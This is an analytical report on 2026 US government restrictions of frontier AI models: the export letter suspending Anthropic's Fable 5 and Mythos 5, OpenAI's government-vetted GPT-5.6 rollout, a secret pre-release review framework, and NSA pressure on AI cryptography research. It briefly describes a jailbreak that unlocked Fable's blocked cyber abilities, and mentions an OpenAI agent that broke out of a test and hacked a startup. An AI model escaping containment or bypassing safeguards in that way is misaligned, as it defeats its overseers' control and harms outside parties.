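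Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to David Sacks, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had contacted it that same Friday, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, Anthropic had only hours to respond.

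In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check its customers' nationality, Americans lost access too, though Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

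### How using a model became an export

Export law usually concerns things that cross a border, and Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. Lutnick reached the model in three steps:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter. From that moment the company needs a licence for the exports the letter names. The bureau gives no public notice and asks for no comments. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.
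2. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export specialist told Reuters that the department had never used that section before.
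3. Under the "deemed export" rule, anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the licence requirement applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

Few officials had to agree to the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

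The third step is the weakest, because the rule covers only the "release" of technology or source code. Fable customers send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

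The government has two possible replies. First, it could point to distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But export rules already treat a similar risk leniently. An engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version is not a deemed export.

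Rozenshtein suggests a better reply, that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. Working attack code, for example, might count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled cyber tool, and the user clearly receives it. This argument would justify a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not distinguish the dangerous ones, which was in dispute. It also does not explain why the ban applied to foreigners of every nationality when the military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries. Mayer Brown calls that worldwide reach "without precedent".

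No court has settled any of this, so the government can use the same legal theory again. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

Customers may also have duties under the theory. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee who uses such a tool could receive a deemed export without logging in to the AI company's service. To keep its American customers during a similar ban, an AI company would also need to know the nationality of those customers' staff. Companies that already check identities, as Anthropic now does for Mythos, are closer to being able to do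 this. A repeat of the June order might then cut off only foreigners, which would mean as much state control as before but less withdrawal from the market.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's filters block as a precaution.

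Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). On June 14, more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and the number of signatures later passed 120.

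The tests show that what Amazon got out of Fable was ordinary, but they do not rule out that a patient attacker might have got much more by developing the same trick. Anthropic replied that outside testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks hacking abilities across the board. It also conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

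Officials gave several explanations for the order. Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence but gave no details. Two days later a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would exploit the flaw, but cites only anonymous sources. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check these accounts.

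Hostility between the administration and Anthropic may also have played a part. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. The request to OpenAI later that month weakens this explanation, since OpenAI had no quarrel of this kind with the administration. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration probably explain why it received an order and OpenAI a request, but not why officials wanted to restrict both companies' models.

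### The return of Mythos and Fable

Talks began at once, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting officials almost daily and Lutnick holding regular calls with the company. On June 26 he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed off sale. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were. If they had been ranking the two products by danger, one would expect Fable 5 to return first.

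Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that his letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

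Anthropic also announced commitments of its own, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- Government testers would get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- The company would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes.
- It would set up teams, and set aside computing power, for joint research with the government.
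- It would help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The technical fix was modest by comparison. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own testers did not think the original Fable was poorly protected.

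State control continued after the formal controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the other members of Project Glasswing, but that day it was still coordinating with the government over which of them could have Mythos 5 back.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before the Anthropic order. According to Quartz (2026), two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted the company to stagger the release. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo on June 25 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The preview opened the next day.

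OpenAI called its participation voluntary but objected publicly, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new family, did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It did not name the approved customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions. Commerce then cleared the model for general release, Stan (2026) reported on July 8 in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI released it to the public the next day. Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, which he described as a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune, 2026).

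| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before the restriction | The public, for three days | Glasswing partners, for three days | None; the model was new |
| What the government used | Export licence requirement | Export licence requirement | A request |
| Customers during the restriction | None | None for 14 days, then listed US organizations | About 20, each approved by the government |
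| End of the restriction | June 30; back on sale July 1 | June 30, with wider access still under discussion | On general sale July 9 |
| Length | 18 days | 18 days, the last four with partial access | 13 days |

The request to OpenAI left fewer public traces than an order would have. Officials wrote no public rule, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal, and customers could hardly sue to restore access they had never had. Without the press reports and OpenAI's own statement, the episode would have looked like an ordinary staged launch. OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, since its main competitor, Anthropic, had to withdraw its two best models two weeks earlier because of a government letter.

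### "Digital nuclear weapons"

On June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke in Washington at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business. According to the prepared text in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he recalled conversations about frontier models with the President's national security and economic advisers. He said it would not be misplaced to call the models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

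Ratcliffe used the phrase in a speech arguing that the CIA should buy commercial technology faster. He cited nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and a new office to deal with companies, and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. Although the phrase suggests the state monopoly of 1946, he did not propose to own the models, classify them or stop their sale to the public.

His comparison is still evidence that alarm had spread beyond the Commerce Department to the President's closest advisers, but it is poor evidence of what they would do about it. He made it 18 days after the strongest measure any government had taken against a frontier model, and on the day that measure ended. A forecaster who waited for such language before expecting action would have been too late.

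### What an observer could have known on June 11

Several general signs were visible the day before the order. Officials had worried about Mythos since April, and on June 2 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on the review of new models. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases. "Is informed" letters were already familiar in the chip trade.

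Other evidence suggested that a ban was unlikely. The new review scheme was voluntary, and the bureau had advised publicly that remote use is not an export. The Trump administration had abandoned an earlier rule that would have put model weights under export control. Fable was already on sale, and the government had helped to test it. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release, although that became public only after the ban. An observer who knew of the approval on June 11 would have become more confident that the government would not ban Fable, but the ban came within a day.

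The specific warnings were all private: Amazon's report, its contact with officials and, if Sacks is right, the request to fix or remove the model. A forecaster who gave a government shutdown of Fable that month a 2% chance would have been badly surprised but not careless. When a few officials can impose a restriction by letter, forecasters do better to estimate a baseline risk for each new release than to wait for signs of trouble with a particular one.

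The reversal was easier to foresee. By June 15 both sides had signalled that they wanted a quick settlement, negotiators were meeting daily, and the dispute was about a technique that engineers could block. OpenAI's release was even easier to foresee, because Altman had told staff that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview. It came 13 days after.

### Precedent, or proof that access returns

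People who see June as a precedent can point to what Kessler told Congress in July. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that companies had now seen that his bureau could restrict their models if they ignored the route in the June 2 order. On this view, the 18 days matter less than the threat they created. The government gave up little by sending the letter, no judge ruled on it, and Lutnick kept the right to repeat it. OpenAI accepted limits two weeks later without receiving a letter. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

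The opposite view starts from how soon the models came back. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had lost a product. It and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, and foreign competitors' models remained available. Patent secrecy orders show how much this commercial pressure matters. Agencies rarely lift them in peacetime, and hardly anyone misses an invention that never reached the market. Fable's absence, by contrast, cost Anthropic sales every day and kept the dispute in the news. Lutnick settled for one new filter and some fairly general promises.

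The June restrictions are good evidence for both views, because the views concern different outcomes. They raise the probability of state control, since officials showed they could stop a sale within hours and choose a model's customers by name. They lower the probability that such control leads to a long withdrawal from the market, at least for a general-purpose model that the public already uses. The two cases are not independent observations, because the same officials handled both within a few weeks and the first case changed how OpenAI behaved in the second.

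The quick return also depended on the kind of danger. Engineers could block Amazon's technique, and officials could test the fix and declare the matter closed. If a model resisted its developer's control, negotiators would have no such fix to agree on. Congress has begun to consider that case. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in the House in July, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a startup. Such a statute would give officials a firmer legal basis than export law for switching off a model. The Commerce Department could also publish a general control on models above some technical threshold, which Mayer Brown raises as a possibility. Either step would be public and harder to undo in 18 days than a letter to one company.

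## Executive Order 14409: classified review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic. The order set up a standing procedure through which developers can let the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies test their strongest new models before release. The order is public, but officials finished the detailed rules in August and have kept them secret. In December, Axios reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but did not name any. If the report is right, officials have been controlling AI models with almost no public record.

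### The order step by step

The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 describes this procedure:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop secret tests of a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting White House advisers, the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency.
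3. If the model does cross it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must keep the developer's information confidential and protect its intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

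The government's 30 days come before the partners' turn, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If a company used all 30 days and then kept its model with partners for 13 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it about six weeks after the government did. Some press reports mistakenly treated the 30 days as the whole wait before public release, including Breaking Defense (2026), which described early access for 30 days "prior to publication".

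Nothing in section 3 of the order lets officials refuse a model's release, even if they test the model and find it alarming. The final clause states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

An earlier draft was apparently much stricter. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, it required a 90-day review before release. The site also mentions reports, unconfirmed by the White House, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied by telephone. The 90-day figure is second-hand, and the government has withheld a draft dated May 24 that might settle the question. If the figure is right, officials cut the review period by two-thirds and made the review voluntary. On June 2 an observer could reasonably have concluded that the government was backing away from control, and would have been shocked by the export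 letter of June 12.

### Memorandum 11 and the data centres

On June 5 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's own use of AI. It orders that the best frontier models be made "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. This could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support.

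Data centres hold the weights, and a thief who copied them could run the model beyond anyone's control. Officials who help a company design protection for its weights learn where the weights are and who can reach them, which they would need to know to take charge of a model, but they gain no say over the company's customers. The memorandum is therefore a weak sign of state control. It is no sign of withdrawal from the market, since a government that wants the best models for its own staff has a reason to keep their developers in business.

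### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and they produced a seven-page document dated July 31. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. On August 4 officials went through the finished version with a group of companies, and people briefed on the meetings described the document to Axios.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order mentioned only cyber abilities, so the new wording could let officials cover a model that is good at biology, for instance, without a new order.

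During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The June export letter had barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models, but the framework's limits would apply to Americans too. These limits would hinder a company whose engineers rely on its newest model for their work.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which the order does not mention, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models in time, because published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a company can switch off a closed model. Industry policy may better explain the exclusion. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen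 Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. A developer could escape review by publishing its model's weights, but it would be giving away the product it sells.

Models that a company keeps for its own staff may also escape review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months before any review. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, calls this a loophole, arguing that the world's best AI abilities are in undisclosed models. It wants companies to disclose state-of-the-art models at every stage of development. If officials adopted that proposal, state control would begin well before a company had a product to withdraw.

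Outsiders have also lost a source of information about the tests. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the order.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

Trusted partners get the newest models before their competitors do. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The government has published neither a list of partners nor the conditions for joining.

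Outsiders know little about the selection, and most of what they know comes from a lawsuit. In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. But the law required it to describe what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the descriptions.

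Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI laboratories naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it drew the names from customer lists submitted to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. So companies appear to propose customers, and officials appear to clear them. Comparing the lists with the messages would show whether officials had rejected any customer a company wanted, but both are secret.

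The messages run from June 25 to September 17, an average of one every three days. The first came five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were choosing customers before they had finished the rules for doing so. Several messages may concern the same model, so we can't infer the number of models from the number of messages.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes. A White House official replied that the government does not approve companies' releases. Both statements can be true, because officials can approve every early customer without formally approving the release.

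It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) cited a report that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared models with partners. Britain is a close ally, and its testers were not customers. If the report is right, officials were willing to put American access first even when commercial competition was not at stake.

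### The accord of September 29

In late September the administration added a public agreement to the secret framework. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing the Vice President praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

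The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company has until December 31 to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor to monitor safety as well. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

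The accord adds little state control for now, because an auditor hired by the company cannot stop a sale. It could add more if the commitments become binding, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports the White House was considering. Officials would then already have auditors and standards to build on. Unlike almost everything in the unpublished framework, the December 31 deadline for each company to name an auditor is easy to check.

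### Whether the review is voluntary

The order's text supports the government's claim that the review is voluntary. It does not require companies to submit models, and it sets no penalty for those that decline. But the clause that denies a licensing power applies only to "this section", and another clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including export control. Officials cannot use the order to demand a licence, but they can still send a company an export letter, as Lutnick did ten days after Trump signed the order.

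This threat is the best reason to doubt that companies can freely refuse. The head of the export bureau told Congress in July that companies had seen what his bureau could do if they ignored the process set out in the order. Lutnick also seemed to want approval. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that he wanted all relevant parts of the government to have "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

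Federal purchasing adds to the pressure on developers to accept review. The order directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate, and Memorandum 11 promises wide use by national-security staff. A developer that refused a review would probably win little of that business. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were suggesting ways to keep federal contracts flowing.

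The purchasing argument is weaker than the export argument. The order does not make review a condition of a federal contract, so the argument depends on how officials would treat a company that refused review. The purchasing argument also does not apply to a developer that does not need government customers, whereas an export letter can apply to any developer with foreign users or staff.

Lawyers advised clients to prepare for the review even though it is voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026) titled its note on the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", and stressed that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, would designate the models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider leaving up to 30 days for the government in their release schedules. If companies plan this way,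 the review can become routine without enforcement.

The NSA's voluntary scheme for cryptography papers in the 1980s gave authors a review panel and left them free to publish regardless of its advice. The 2026 order provides no appeal and states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. If a company declined the review, released its model and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the review is voluntary. So far no company has said publicly that it did this.

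Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, without legal authority. The strength of this argument depends on whether companies can refuse the review. The government needs a statute to forbid a sale, but not to test a model that a company submits voluntarily. The only record the government listed on the framework's legal authority is the May 24 draft of the executive order, which it is withholding.

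### The case for secrecy and its critics

In its October letter, the government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists, and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberations.

These reasons are strongest for the tests. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it, and hackers could learn from a published list of tests which abilities worry the NSA most. There is also a case for hiding the partners' names, since they hold models that attackers would like to steal. It is harder to see the harm in publishing the basic procedure, such as who decides, how long a review can take and whether a company can appeal. Officials had already gone through the framework with the largest companies,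 and the press reported much of its outline the same day.

Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research organization, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Competitors also object. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are big, and that open-source developers were largely left out. A small laboratory cannot tell whether its next model will need a review, or plan its launch around one. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

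The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### Refusals that nobody announces

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei approves of the government's approach, so he had no obvious motive to make it sound sinister. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause encryption research. VandeHei's article also mentions that request.

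VandeHei names no model, company, date or source for his sentence about rejected models. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, or that they sent a model back for better safeguards and the company sold it a month later. "Pulled back" could refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already public cases. He also does not say what power officials used, which matters because the order gives them no power to reject anything. The sentence could describe anything from officials permanently blocking several finished products to companies agreeing to delays that officials suggested.

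Whatever happened, outsiders are more likely to notice some kinds of intervention than others:

| What officials do | What outsiders can see | Known case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model already on sale | A sudden outage | Fable 5 |
| Ask a company to limit a launch | A statement by the company, or a leak | GPT-5.6 |
| Ask for changes during a review | A later launch, which looks like an ordinary delay | None with details |
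| Reject a model before its announcement | Nothing, unless someone talks | Only the unnamed models in VandeHei's report |

The company's own explanation may not reveal whether officials blocked a release either. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reported this as the company's own decision, and there is no evidence that officials were involved. But if officials secretly rejected a model, the company could give the same explanation.

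A count of public cases may therefore be too low. GPT-5.6 is the only model that officials are publicly known to have restricted before its general release. If "several" means three, and all three were further models the public never heard about, the true number would be four times the public count. If VandeHei was referring only to the June cases, the public count is already complete. One sentence in a news report is not enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

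Hidden rejections also make silence weaker evidence that no model was rejected. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will reject a model in the next three months, and that the public learns of one rejection in four. If officials reject one model, there is a 75% chance that the public won't hear about it. If they reject none, there will be no rejection to report. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore 0.75, and after three months without a reported rejection, the forecaster's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 43%. Someone who assumed that every rejection becomes public would lower it much further.

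The Patent Office publishes yearly totals of secrecy orders without revealing secrets. If the government published a similar annual count of models reviewed, delayed and rejected, attackers would learn very little from it, and forecasters would no longer have to guess these numbers.

The undercount affects estimates of state control much more than estimates of withdrawal from the market, because outsiders who miss a secret refusal can still see whether strong new models go on sale. Such models kept going on sale in the autumn of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went through the government's voluntary tests and was on general sale by November 10. Secret reviews may have delayed or changed some models, but they had not stopped new ones from reaching the public.

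## Curbs on AI cryptography research and clearances for laboratory staff

In the autumn of 2026 the National Security Agency, which was already testing unreleased models, reportedly asked three AI companies to stop a line of research. Models at two of them had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. By December the agency was also considering whether people in the AI industry should need a security clearance for such work. No model left the market as a result. The reported request targeted research rather than finished products, and the NSA had tried to restrict academics' research in a similar way in the 1970s.

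### From private warnings to public alarm

The companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

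According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" since October, Google nearly halted its cryptography research in November, and OpenAI also paused. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

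The public learned of all this within about a week. On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, one of the foundations of post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. On December 2 the NSA cited private disclosures by AI companies and called for an immediate speed-up of the move to these ciphers, with the backing of eight large technology companies. Its notice described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". A second notice that day, from the NSA and two other federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The notices do not strictly conflict, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. Still,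 bitcoin fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

On December 5 the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements to calm people. "The world is not ending," an unnamed US official says in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The next day Reuters reported on possible new rules, and the NSA responded to the report on December 8.

The pause cannot have covered all cryptography work. Anthropic published its lattice papers while its research was reportedly on hold, so either it had finished that work earlier or the NSA's request concerned other lines of research. In their joint statement, the companies say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to those papers.

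### What is on the record

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some current cryptography and told the government | Anthropic, OpenAI and the federal notices of December 2 |
| The companies restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The government should decide how code-breaking research proceeds | OpenAI's Sam Altman, on a podcast |
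| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources, in several news outlets |
| The NSA wanted later work confined to a small team | Unnamed sources of the *New York Times* |
| Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November | Unnamed sources of Reuters; only one for Anthropic |
| The NSA is weighing clearances and other rules | Two unnamed sources of Reuters |

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say in their joint statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They announce no pause. They write in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities, and they cite an argument against slowing such research. The White House circulated the statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. Clayton's remarks,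 as quoted by Caputo and colleagues, do not mention a request to stop.

In reply, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping companies protect themselves from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). This could be true even if the agency had halted work in one field. The NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

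The request very probably happened. Several newsrooms reported it, no one named has denied it, and Altman's remarks fit it. He said the government had "correctly" claimed the decision about "who sees what when". But the newsrooms may share sources, so their reports do not count as separate confirmations.

The evidence for the proposed rules is weaker, and some retellings overstate how settled they are. Reuters reported that the NSA was "weighing" restrictions, but Reuters could not determine whether the agency meant them as formal requirements. Wheatley (2026), retelling the same report in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, writes that the agency "intends to require" clearances. Wheatley also dates the order to halt work to the week before December 6, which is hard to reconcile with pauses that began in October and November. A forecast question that accepts any press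 report as proof could resolve based on such an error.

### The argument over slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a slowdown while the request was in the news. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes two meanings of "pause": careful disclosure, which she supports, and slower discovery, which she opposes. When a discovery threatens systems in use, she argues, defenders need time to assess and fix them, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies.

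Goldwasser reasons that people can trust a cipher only because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If research stops, the weaknesses remain, but defenders get no warning of them. She also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument does not depend on that interest. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

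The first argument for withholding findings is that replacing a cipher takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to finish moving their own systems to a replacement in the first half of 2027. Many organizations with older equipment and smaller staffs will take longer, and publishing an attack method before they finish would help attackers more than defenders. Goldwasser would accept most of this. Pausing the research needs a further argument, and one is the fear of theft, because spies cannot steal a result that nobody has produced. VandeHei points out that the laboratories guard their own work and that no outside body checks how well they do it.

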